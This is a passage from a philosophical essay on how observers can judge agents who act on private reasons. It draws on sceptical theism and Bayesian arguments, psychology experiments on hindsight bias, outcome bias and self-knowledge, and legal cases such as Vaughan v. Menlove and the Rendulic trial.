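Wykstra originally went further and said that suffering should not reduce anyone's confidence in God at all. In *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, Almeida and Oppy (2003) used Bayes' theorem to argue against this claim. If there is no reason for the suffering, people are certain not to find one. Their failure to find one is therefore some evidence that there is none, unless d is exactly zero, meaning that they would be certain to fail even if there were a reason. Almeida and Oppy also imagine astronomers discovering trillions of intelligent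 beings on other planets, all living in unrelieved misery, which on Wykstra's original view would not count against God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later called his claim "reckless" and accepted that the evidence tilts towards atheism, though not far enough to justify believing it.

Michael Bergmann argued in 2001 that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of, or the connections we know of between them, are representative of all there are. His defence does not require d to be low. Similarly, a gardener who has only grown habaneros shouldn't generalise about when all hot peppers flower. We may also know the relevant good but miss its connection to the evil, just as a novice at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win but may have no idea how a particular move will help.

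If Bergmann is right, we cannot assign a value to d, so with a starting probability of 0.3, the final probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

### Would such doubt paralyse moral judgment?

Almeida and Oppy object that this doubt would also apply to ordinary moral judgments. Suppose a passer-by sees the attack on the girl and could easily and safely stop it. She has a strong reason to stop it and can think of no reason not to, so she infers, as Rowe does, that there is none, and concludes that she should step in. If we cannot say how likely it is that some unknown good justifies God in not intervening, it is hard to see how we could say how likely it is that one would justify her in not intervening.

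Their other example is a choice of breakfast. Whether someone eats Weetbix this morning might, through some unimaginable chain of causes, decide the next federal election. People ignore this possibility because they think it extremely unlikely. Someone who refused to assign it any probability, even a tiny one, could not decide by reasoning whether to eat the cereal and might as well toss a coin.

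Some theists reply that God has commanded them to prevent such crimes. Almeida and Oppy accept that a believer can say this, but she is then relying on revelation, and Bergmann's argument was supposed to rely only on the limits of human understanding. She may also have to explain how she knows that God isn't misleading her for some reason she cannot see. In a passage that Almeida and Oppy quote in *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, Bergmann and Michael Rea answered that the objection does not show that sceptical theism "as such" undermines ordinary moral practice.

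David Anderson replies by distinguishing an evil from permitting it. A parent who could force her child to do his homework may let him decide, because having the choice will teach him responsibility. If he then gets a low mark, the mark itself needn't do any good. God might likewise have a reason to leave people free to attack or rescue one another, and this would give the passer-by no reason to hold back. Tomaszewski (2017), in *A Geachian Cure for Morally Paralyzed Skeptical Theists*, starts instead from Peter Geach's observation that the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it modifies, as the meaning of "big" does when we call something a big mouse but not a big animal. What makes someone a good human being may therefore differ from what would make something a good god.

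Daniel Howard-Snyder argues that doubt about what we ought to do comes from the view that it depends on all the consequences of our acts. On that view, nobody knows what they ought to do, whatever they think about God. If what we ought to do depends instead on facts that people can usually find out, doubts about unknown goods don't prevent us from knowing it.

The most important reply for judging human conduct is that we may know a fair sample of the considerations that bear on what people ought to do, even if we don't for what God ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptical theists have not developed this reply at length, and the philosopher Sharon Street has argued that it is less promising than it seems. But the claim about human beings is plausible without the claim about God. Observers have been agents themselves, and they have heard thousands of explanations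 and sometimes found out whether they were true. They can therefore roughly estimate d for many kinds of human act.

Almeida and Oppy also discuss a referee's suggestion that ignorance matters less when someone has to act, because a person facing a choice must go by the best information she has, while someone assessing an argument about God can suspend judgment. They answer that ignorance can matter a great deal in practice, since a person who had no idea whether the floorboards were rotten would not step onto them with confidence.

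Still, the referee's distinction is useful for observers. A witness who can still prevent a killing may reasonably intervene even if there is only a moderate chance that it is unjustified, because she can apologise for a mistaken interruption but cannot reverse a death. Once the act is over, she can usually withhold blame until she knows more. Moses protests when the boy is already dead, so he could have waited for the explanation, though he did not know whether Khidr would kill again.

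### What the agent says

An explanation is evidence of innocence only to the extent that justified agents are more likely to offer it than unjustified ones. In the earlier example, 37 puzzling acts remain when d is 0.9, and 30 of them are unjustified. If the observer asks all 37 agents to explain themselves, and nine in ten of both the justified and the unjustified give a plausible story, there is still an 81 per cent chance that an agent who gives one did wrong.

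Now suppose the explanation is easy to check, so that only 9 per cent of the unjustified agents would risk giving it. On average, 2.7 of them do so, along with 6.3 of the 7 justified agents. An agent who gives this explanation now has a 30 per cent chance of having acted without justification. "Ask the nurse who was with me" is better evidence than "I meant well" because a liar takes a much bigger risk in saying it.

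An agent's silence about her reasons can also be evidence that she had no good one. Rowe argued that a loving God would not stay silent while people suffer. A loving parent may put a child through a painful operation for reasons the child cannot understand, but she stays with the child while it is in pain. Sceptical theists answer that God's silence, too, may serve a good we don't know of. With human agents, we can ask how often people who have a good reason keep it to themselves. An employee who missed a meeting because his daughter was in hospital will probably mention it. A doctor's silence is much weaker evidence if explaining herself would reveal another patient's illness.

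Whether to believe an explanation also depends on who gives it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employee has some reason to accept his boss's account of a new policy simply because the boss gave it. He loses that reason when he remembers how often the boss has misled him about such things.

### What the agent has done before

An agent's record is most useful if someone has checked it. Suppose a doctor's colleagues were once just as puzzled by twenty of her earlier decisions, looked into all of them, and found that nineteen were justified. They can start from a probability of roughly one in twenty that her next puzzling decision is unjustified. They don't need to estimate d separately, because the record already consists of decisions for which they had seen no reason. Twenty decisions is a small sample, however, and the figure would mislead them if they had looked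 into only the decisions she was willing to explain. It would also mislead them if she knew which decisions they were going to check, since experiments have found that some people exploit information that others cannot see.

Wykstra's condition, in its simple form, seems to rule out evidence of this kind. Justin McBrayer and other critics have objected that it conflicts with ordinary reasoning from past experience. For example, a father whose day-care centre has told him every day for three months that his child slept at nap time concludes that she is asleep today. He would have received the same reports if she happened to be awake today, so the simple condition implies that his belief is unreasonable, when it is plainly reasonable. Similarly, a doctor's ten honest years would look the same if she had decided tonight, for the first time, to harm someone.

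In *Foundations of skeptical theism*, Wykstra and Perrine defend the condition against McBrayer, partly by using a version based on probabilities. Philosophers still debate whether their defense succeeds. In practice, an observer who relies on someone's record can ask how often people with such a record do wrong, without asking whether the record would have been different if this particular act were wrong.

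A series of puzzling acts that nobody has checked is harder to judge. Suppose there are ten, each with a 0.32 probability of being unjustified. If they are independent, the chance that all ten were justified is about 2 per cent. The observer can be nearly certain that at least one act was unjustified, even though each act was probably justified.

Oliveira (2019), in *Skeptical Theism and the Paradox of Evil*, similarly argues that a collection of apparently pointless evils can be evidence against God's existence even if we learn nothing from any single case. The argument draws on the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that some must be mistaken.

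But puzzling acts are often not independent. Perrine and Wykstra compare them to sunrises. In one version of the theory that the Earth orbits the sun, the same side of the Earth always faces the sun. The daily rising and setting of the sun refutes that version, but further sunrises are not evidence against the version in which the Earth also spins. Similarly, a second unexplained act may add little to the first. If Khidr is carrying out God's instructions, there is a reason for all three of his acts. If he is deluded, there is probably no good reason for what he did to the boat or the boy. Moses therefore cannot treat those two acts as separate pieces of evidence against Khidr, the way he could treat the acts of two unconnected strangers.

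### What comes out later

As time passes, an observer has more chances to learn of a reason. Suppose that d, her chance of having seen a reason if there was one, is 0.1 on the day of the act, and that half the reasons hidden on that day come out within a year. After a year, d is 0.55. If she has still heard nothing, the probability that the act was unjustified rises from 0.32 to 0.49. If nine in ten hidden reasons normally come out within a year, it rises to 0.83. Hearing nothing raises the probability only if somebody would have passed the reason on to her.

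Some of Khidr's explanations are easier for other people to check than others. The boat's owners could see the king taking the sound boats and leaving theirs, and the orphans could dig under the wall. But nobody could check what the boy would have become, because Khidr had killed him. Within the story, the prediction has God's authority. Anyone else who gave the same explanation for killing a child would be confessing to murder. Many people would also deny that a future crime, however certain, could justify killing someone who hasn't yet committed it. Telling them more wouldn't change their minds, because they already have all of Khidr's information.

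An observer may also later discover a reason that the agent didn't have. Suppose a vandal had knocked a hole in the boat for fun. The king would still have left it alone, and the owners would have been just as fortunate. An observer who learns about the king still has to find out whether the person who damaged the boat knew about him.

### Acts that observers can judge anyway

Observers can safely conclude that there was no good reason when a good reason would have been easy to see. Suppose a driver leaves her car across the ambulance entrance of a hospital, walks to a café and orders lunch. Almost nothing but an emergency could justify parking there, and people in an emergency don't usually stop for lunch. A witness who watches her for five minutes has a high d, meaning he would probably have seen a good reason if there were one, even though he knows nothing else about her.

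For some acts, the value of d hardly matters, because almost nothing the agent might know could justify them. It is difficult to think of any fact that would justify a prison guard who keeps kicking a handcuffed, unconscious man. If 98 per cent of such acts are unjustified, the probability that a particular one is unjustified stays at about 98 per cent even when d is only 0.1. Almeida and Oppy grant that a terrible crime could in principle prevent the destruction of the world. People are right to give that possibility a negligible probability, as they do with the possibility that a breakfast decides the election.

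An agent may also have a duty to show her reasons. A trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance has to keep accounts. If she spends half of it and has kept none, an observer who doesn't know what she bought can conclude that she failed in that duty, but not yet that she stole the money. If she gives two accounts that contradict each other, he can tell that at least one is false without knowing which. Moses had less basis for judging Khidr, who had made it a condition of their journey that Moses not ask for explanations.

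Specialist choices are the hardest for an outsider to judge, because the reasons for them may depend on a single measurement or on years of training. The difficulty depends on the observer as well as the act. A visitor who sees the doctor on the ward give the second drug has almost no chance of working out why, while a colleague with the chart would recognise most reasons recorded there. A nurse who had seen her measure a normal blood pressure would have good reason to ask her what she was doing.

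## How accurate are observers, and how accurate are agents about themselves?

A nurse who asks the doctor about the injection will probably ask in the morning, when he already knows whether the patient lived. To judge the doctor fairly, the nurse has to picture the decision as it looked at two o'clock. The doctor has to describe it from memory, with her reputation at stake. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do both.

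### Knowing how it turned out

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 article, Fischhoff asked students about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains and suffered in the mountains, while the Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the ground. One group of students read only a description of the campaign and estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four other groups read the same description plus a sentence that gave one of these outcomes as the real one. Each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

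On average, students who read no outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them a 57 per cent chance. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with 80 to 100 students each time, and also used accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases of psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome had been more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

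The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. According to the description, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

People may be right to change their estimates when they learn an outcome, because someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. Fischhoff therefore told 80 more students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. He also asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who hadn't been told the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't.

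The doctor's colleagues are in much the same position as the students in this last experiment. If the patient died, they are likely to think the doctor should have seen the danger coming, and a slightly odd entry in the chart will now look like a warning. This is a particular problem for perspectivists who judge conduct by the agent's evidence. An observer could have all the doctor's evidence and still misjudge what it supported, because he already knows the outcome.

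FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, using the version in which people try to disregard the outcome. Seda and colleagues failed in 2025 and concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. There is much more evidence for hindsight bias in general. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate. Many of those studies used other methods, such as quiz questions, so the general tendency is better established than the size of the shift in Fischhoff's stories.

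A verdict that seems to come from hindsight may also have other grounds. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) begins with an earthquake that killed about 300 people in an Italian city. In 2012 a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had not warned the public. Bernstein thinks the court probably overestimated what they could have known. But the judge's written reasons blamed them for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring the residents, and both can be faults even if no earthquake follows. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014.

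### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight makes a bad outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) examined whether a bad outcome also directly makes people think worse of a decision, even when they know exactly how likely that outcome was.

Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results is often sensible when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not. Suppose that 200 patients have an operation. For 100 of them, the surgeon carefully checked that they were fit for surgery, and 5 die. For the other 100, the surgeon didn't check, and 20 die. An observer who cannot see who checked starts with a 50 per cent probability that a given patient's surgeon was careless. Of the 25 patients who died, 20 had a careless surgeon, so a death raises that probability to 80 per cent. Of the 175 who survived, 80 had a careless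 surgeon, so survival lowers it only to 46 per cent. It therefore makes sense to investigate deaths first.

An observer who already knows everything a surgeon knew learns nothing from the result about how well the surgeon decided. Baron and Hershey tried to create this situation. They asked 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision concerned a man of 55 with a heart condition. A bypass would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the man recovers, and in another he dies.

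| Decision to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after death |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The students rated the success higher in 44 per cent of all the matched pairs of cases and the failure higher in 9 per cent. In the rest they gave equal ratings, often because they remembered their earlier answer.

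Baron and Hershey asked these students to rate the quality of the physician's thinking, which a later death cannot change. An objectivist might still defend the students on the grounds that, given all the facts, the physician ought not to have performed an operation that was going to kill the man, but that is a judgment about the operation rather than the thinking behind it. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no, yet still rated the successes higher.

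The students may have suspected that a physician would know more than the story mentioned, so Baron and Hershey asked 40 people about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can have inside knowledge. In one, a man gives up a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is a reasonable bet because it is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he kept the $200, they still took account of how the gamble would have turned out, rating his decision at 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

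In the last experiment, the better decision had the worse result. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for them both, and that every red card drawn would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. For some of the students, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. If every mix was equally likely to begin with, drawing a red card raises the chance of another red from that deck to two-thirds, and drawing a black card lowers it to one-third. A classmate who drew red and then switched was therefore giving up the better deck, while one who drew black was right to switch.

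Of the 29 students who read that this classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These samples were small, particularly the first. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment online in a preregistered study of 692 people and also found that outcomes affect how people rate decisions. Outcome bias is therefore better supported than Fischhoff's original result.

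Baron and Hershey think people learn a useful rule, that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, and keep applying it where it doesn't work. This would make the bias hard for the doctor's colleagues to notice, because they lack some of her information and so have a good reason to consider how the patient fared. Once she has told them everything and they believe her, they should stop counting the result against her, but the experiments suggest they will find this difficult.

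### How observers explain what they see

In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own conduct by their situation and other people's by their character. For example, a man who shouts at a waiter would blame the slow service, while the people at the next table would think he is bad-tempered. Psychology textbooks taught this view for decades. If it were right, observers would regularly blame character for acts that the agent's circumstances explain.

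Malle, Knobe and Nelson report in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* that the evidence does not support the textbook account of the actor–observer asymmetry. In 2006 Malle combined 173 studies of the effect and found an average difference of between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method. The average fell to zero when he corrected for journals' probable preference for positive results. A few studies that found the effect became famous, while many that found no effect, or the reverse, went almost unnoticed.

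The classic difference does appear when people explain something bad, which matters for blame. They tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. The difference reverses when they explain something good, because they give themselves more credit for successes and others less, so the two patterns cancel out in the average.

Malle and his colleagues think the old theory relied on the wrong comparison. An explanation of a deliberate act can give the agent's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which she acted, or the background to those reasons, such as her upbringing or personality. "She thought none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives a reason for not voting. "She is lazy" gives only background, since people don't decide not to vote by considering their own laziness.

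In their first study, 139 students described the last time they had tried to explain something they had done and something another person had done. For deliberate acts, they gave an average of 1.31 reasons when explaining themselves and 0.70 when explaining someone else. They mentioned background factors an average of 0.62 times for themselves and 1.14 times for others. When they gave other people's reasons, they were more likely to mention what the person wanted than what the person believed. The researchers found much the same differences across six studies and no support for the textbook effect.

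The doctor's case on the ward fits these results. Anyone can guess that she wanted to help the patient, because doctors usually do. Her belief that the pressure was dangerously low is much harder to guess, because it came from one reading that nobody else saw. An observer who cannot guess that belief may explain her choice by saying that she is tired, stubborn or fond of unusual drugs.

In the fifth study, observers close to the agent gave as many belief reasons as agents did, nearly one for each act, while more distant observers gave only a little over half as many. Observers' motives also affect how many reasons they mention. In the sixth study, ordinary observers gave 1.04 reasons for each act, while observers trying to manage the impression the agent made gave 1.81, about the same as the agents. A loyal colleague and a hostile one could therefore explain the same injection very differently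 even if they knew the same facts.

The researchers counted explanations and did not check whether they were true. An agent who gives more reasons than an observer may know more about why she acted, or may only be better at making herself sound reasonable.

### How well people predict themselves

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared people's predictions with what happened. They started from the finding that people expect to behave more generously than their peers, which cannot be true of most people. Either people are too cynical about others, or they think too well of themselves despite knowing their own intentions.

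In one experiment, 83 per cent of a group of Cornell University students expected to buy a daffodil at an upcoming charity sale and guessed, on average, that 56 per cent of their fellow students would. Five weeks later, according to a newspaper article by Benedict Carey, only 43 per cent of them bought one. They had overestimated each other by 13 points and themselves by 40. In another experiment, students predicted that they would give $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that others would give $1.83. Students who actually had the choice gave $1.53.

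In the daffodil experiment, 40 more of every 100 students expected to buy a flower than did, so at least 40 must have been wrong about themselves. Someone who predicted that nobody would buy one would have been wrong about 43, so the students' knowledge of their own minds gave them very little advantage.

Epley and Dunning found that people readily use information about how others have behaved to predict what a stranger will do, but are reluctant to use it to predict their own behavior and rely on their intentions instead. A student's intention to buy a daffodil is real private information, but she gives it too much weight and forgets that she may be short of money or late for class that day.

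People's predictions about their own conduct are still useful. In *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people overestimate how likely they are to do desirable things such as vote, but that their predictions distinguish fairly well between those who will and those who won't. So an observer shouldn't take a promise at face value, but can reasonably expect more from someone who makes it than from someone who doesn't.

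Observers' greater accuracy in these experiments is also limited to predictions about groups. A person who correctly guesses that about half of all students will buy a flower still can't tell whether the student in front of him will. The doctor's colleagues may have a good sense of how often doctors forget to record a reading, which gives them a starting probability, but they need other evidence to judge what happened on this particular night.

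The gap between how people see themselves and how they see others may be largest for bad behaviour. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* reports experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley in which people thought they would feel worse than others after doing something unethical, and that they were less capable of extreme wrongdoing. They claimed less superiority when comparing good deeds. Klein and Epley think this is partly because people judge themselves by their intentions, which are usually decent. The difference was smaller among people who tended to suspect their own motives. An agent may sincerely say "I would never have done that" and still be a poor judge of what she would do under pressure.

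### What friends can see

When people predict their own generosity, they are judging a trait on which they most want to look good, and they may know themselves better in other respects. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, the psychologist Simine Vazire (2010) asked which traits people judge best in themselves and which their friends judge better. Her theory is that the answer depends on how easy a trait is to observe and how much people care about having it. People should be the better judges of how much they worry, because worry is hard for others to see and people are fairly willing to admit to it. Friends should be better at judging intelligence, since it is easier for others to see and people care too much about their own to judge it calmly.

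Vazire had 165 people rate themselves, collected ratings of them from friends and strangers, and then gave the participants a series of behavioural tests. The participants were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, while their friends were the best judges of their intelligence and creativity. All three groups were about equally good at judging talkativeness and other signs of an outgoing personality.

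In Vazire's summary for the Association for Psychological Science, some people overestimated their intelligence or looks and others underestimated them, so their self-ratings had almost no relation to the truth. Close friends and relatives often rated people higher than those people rated themselves, but they still rated more intelligent people above less intelligent ones. A friend's rating can therefore be too high and still be more informative than the person's own.

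Agents judge their own everyday behaviour little or no better than people who know them well. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl had participants carry a device that recorded short samples of sound over four days, then compared the participants' actual behaviour with ratings that the participants and their friends or relatives had given. The friends and relatives were as accurate as the participants, and each often knew something the other didn't. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes an earlier study in which acquaintances predicted people's behaviour in a laboratory slightly better than the people themselves did for nearly every trait, including assertiveness and talkativeness.

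These studies concern what people are generally like, so they don't show who would be right about a single injection. Vazire's tests also didn't cover honesty, which her theory suggests would be hard for anyone to judge. People very much want to think they are honest, and a good liar gives friends little to observe.

### Kant and hidden motives

Kant doubted whether people know their own motives at all. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same fair price as everyone else. He may do it because it is right or because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The customers cannot tell which, since they would pay the same price either way.

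Kant thought that the shopkeeper might not know the real motive either. Sometimes we examine ourselves as hard as we can and find no motive except duty that seems strong enough to explain a sacrifice we made. Even then, he thought, we cannot rule out that secret self-love was the real cause, because we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have. For the same reason, he doubted that anyone could identify one certain example of an act done purely from duty.

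This doubt does little to weaken Anscombe's claim about intention. The shopkeeper knows, without watching himself, that he is giving the right change and that he means to. But he may not know whether he would have given it if nobody could ever have found out. An observer cannot learn this by asking him, but an economist can sometimes create that situation and see what people do.

### Choosing not to know

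In the simplest experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), each participant could either take $6 and give a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. About 74 per cent chose the equal split.

In another version, participants still saw that one option paid them $6 and the other paid them $5, but they couldn't see what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make the $6 option better for the stranger too. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but about 44 per cent didn't. When the payments were the same as before, only about 38 per cent of participants chose the equal split.

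A participant who doesn't click can truthfully say that she didn't know she was costing the stranger $4. Her evidence even supports her choice, because as far as she knows the stranger will get $3 on average either way, so she might as well take the extra dollar. If only the evidence she has when she chooses counts, it is hard to see what she did wrong. Kiesewetter's rule also counts evidence she ought to have looked for, and it gives a more plausible result here, since she could have found out in a second at no cost.

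Some people leave the button alone to have an excuse, but others are in a hurry or would take the $6 whatever they learned. In 2023 Vu and colleagues combined the results of experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total. They found that 40 per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone had it. They also found evidence that some people avoid it to keep a good opinion of themselves. These people are partly hiding their motives from themselves, as Kant suspected, so if an observer asked why they didn't look, they might give a sincere but wrong answer.

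### Hiding behind chance

Andreoni and Bernheim showed in 2009 that people also exploit what observers cannot see. In their experiment, one person divided $20 with another. Sometimes chance set the division instead and could leave the recipient with nothing. The recipient knew how often chance set the division but saw only the final amount, so someone who received nothing couldn't be sure whether the other person had chosen that.

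In a simplified example, chance leaves the recipient with nothing in 50 of 100 pairs. In the other 50, the giver decides, and 15 givers keep everything. So 65 recipients get nothing, but only 15 of them, or 23 per cent, had a giver who chose that outcome. If the giver always decided, every recipient who got nothing would know that the giver had chosen it.

As Andreoni and Bernheim made chance intervene more often, fewer givers split the money equally and more gave nothing. In another version, the small amount that chance sometimes gave was $1, and the selfish givers tended to give $1 too. Selfish people who had simply stopped pretending to be fair would have kept that dollar, so these givers seem to have paid it to make their choice look like bad luck.

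This is why an agent's good record is weak evidence if she knew when people would check her conduct. A giver who always shared equally when recipients could see who had decided might not do so when they couldn't.

### Which of an agent's reports to believe

The doctor on the ward had private information about the facts, her options, her intention and her deliberation. An observer deciding how much of her account to believe should ask different questions about each.

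Her report of the gauge reading is probably the most reliable part, as long as she is honest. It is a recent memory of a definite number, and she has little reason to deceive herself about it. What she thought the reading meant is less certain, because hindsight affects agents too. In another study Fischhoff describes, he and Ruth Beyth asked people in early 1972 to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's coming visits to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months after the trips, people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed hadn't. If the patient recovers, the doctor may honestly remember being surer of the second drug than she was.

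Her colleagues can probably also trust her about the options she tried, such as the two calls to the heart specialist, which they can check against the telephone records. But they should be more sceptical of any claim about what she would have done if he had answered, because people's predictions about themselves are usually too flattering.

None of these experiments directly tested whether people know what they intend. There are still good philosophical reasons to think they do, and Vazire's finding that people know their own worries best is consistent with those reasons. So if the doctor says she meant to slow the patient's heart, the main question is whether she is telling the truth. But if she adds that she acted only out of concern for the patient, and not to avoid waking a senior doctor, she may be sincere but mistaken.

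The doctor's account of how she reached the decision calls for the most caution. In 1977 Nisbett and his colleague Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explaining their choices often give a plausible theory of why anyone would choose that way, which an outsider could also have given. The choice of stockings was trivial and there were no good reasons for it, so the study doesn't show that a doctor never knows why she preferred one drug to another. But if she gave the second drug out of habit and then noticed that the low reading justified it, she could easily come to remember the reading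 as her reason.

A note in the chart at two in the morning would have helped with much of this. She would have written it before she knew how the patient fared or that anyone would question her, so she couldn't have adjusted it to fit the outcome, though she could still have lied or misunderstood her own motives. Her colleagues could also have compared it with what she remembered later.

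## How do courts judge people who knew more than the court does?

The doctor's colleagues don't have to decide whether she was right to give the second drug. If the patient dies and the family sues, a court has to rule for one side, often years later and partly from a chart the doctor wrote herself. Judges have therefore had to settle how much a verdict should depend on what only the agent knew.

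The twelfth-century French philosopher Peter Abelard thought that human judges should leave intentions to God. In his *Ethics*, a poor mother doesn't have enough clothes to keep her baby warm, so she takes it into her bed out of pity, falls asleep and smothers it. Abelard thought she was not at fault, but he accepted that the bishop should punish her heavily so that she and other women would take more care.

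In *On Sin*, a passage from the *Ethics*, Abelard says that an action has no goodness of its own. He compares it to the sentence "Socrates is seated", which becomes false when Socrates stands up, although the sentence hasn't changed. Likewise, the same action can be good one day and bad the next if the man doing it has a different intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard (1079—1142)* explains that for Abelard an intention is good only if the person intends to show love of God and neighbour and is correct in that intention. People who persecuted the martyrs to please God therefore did not have a good intention, but Abelard denies that they sinned, because they were not acting against their consciences.

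Abelard thinks human judges have to punish deeds because only God sees intentions. He accepts that a judge must therefore sometimes punish a defendant whom the judge privately knows to be innocent. If the accusers bring lying witnesses whom the judge cannot refute in court, Abelard thinks the law obliges the judge to go by the evidence presented.

The bishop's reason for punishing the mother is weak in her case. If she had no other way to keep the baby warm, punishment cannot teach her to be more careful. The punishment also falls equally on careful and careless mothers, whom modern courts usually try to tell apart.

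### A reasonable person in the agent's place

A judge or jury usually imagines a reasonable person in the agent's position, with the information the agent had or should have had, and compares what the agent did with what that person might have done. In the doctor's case, they would imagine a competent doctor who has just measured a dangerously low blood pressure. The virtuous-agent account makes a similar comparison, but with a virtuous person instead of an ordinarily competent one. Judges also have to decide which of the agent's own traits count as part of her "position".

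An English court faced this problem in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly over five weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. He made a sort of chimney through the hay, but the stack burst into flames and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his best judgment and shouldn't have to pay for being unintelligent. The judges replied that liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

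Courts in England and America still make allowances for a blind person or a child but generally not for an adult with poor judgment. This is hard to defend if the purpose is to find out who is at fault, because people don't choose to have poor judgment any more than they choose to be blind. It makes more sense as a way to protect other people, who need to rely on a minimum of care. Blindness is also much easier to prove in court than poor judgment, and harder to fake.

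### The general who expected an attack

In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic retreated from Finland into Norway with Soviet troops behind him. His army removed nearly all the people of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, and destroyed its houses, bridges, roads and ports so that the enemy could not use them. The Soviet army never followed in the strength he had expected. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him for the devastation. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints what the judges said.

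The Hague Regulations allowed an army to destroy enemy property only when the necessities of war urgently required it. The judges accepted that, looking back, one could well conclude that there had been no such necessity, but they said they had to decide only whether Rendulic could honestly have thought it necessary under the conditions as they appeared to him. He knew that the Soviet troops were excellent, that two or three land routes were open to them, and that they had ships to land men behind his lines. The cold and the short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. In October Germany had recalled his four best divisions, about half his strength. The judges noted that gun emplacements and foxholes were still visible in Finnmark, which suggested that his army had prepared for an attack. They acquitted him on this charge, though they convicted him on others.

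The judges also found that the conditions he faced were sufficient to support his conclusion. Without that finding, his honesty would not have saved him. Nor did they excuse commanders whose ignorance was their own fault. Walter Kuntze, another defendant, claimed that he had never heard of any action against Jews and Roma in the region he commanded. The judges answered that reports sent to his headquarters described such action and that he "cannot close his eyes to what is going on around him". They held that a commander who receives an incomplete report has a duty to ask for a fuller one. This is close to Kiesewetter's rule that what people ought to do depends partly on evidence they ought to have looked for.

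Military lawyers now speak of a "Rendulic rule" but still disagree about how to apply it. *Honest Errors* (2021), the Swedish Defence University's announcement for a conference on the case, lists open questions that include what makes information "reasonably available" to a commander and what counts as an honest assessment of it.

The rule is easier to accept than the judges' finding about what Rendulic believed. In the trial transcript published by Harvard Law School, a witness from his command agreed that political reasons had also played a part, and said the command had first decided on a "minor" solution, before the German High Command's order of 28 October. When the prosecutor asked whether destruction for political reasons could count as military necessity, the witness called it "a debatable point" but insisted they had thought the order necessary at the time. There was also reason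 to doubt Rendulic's word. The transcript for 3 February 1948, also published there, includes an argument that documents completely disproved his claim that nobody had taken Finnish hostages.

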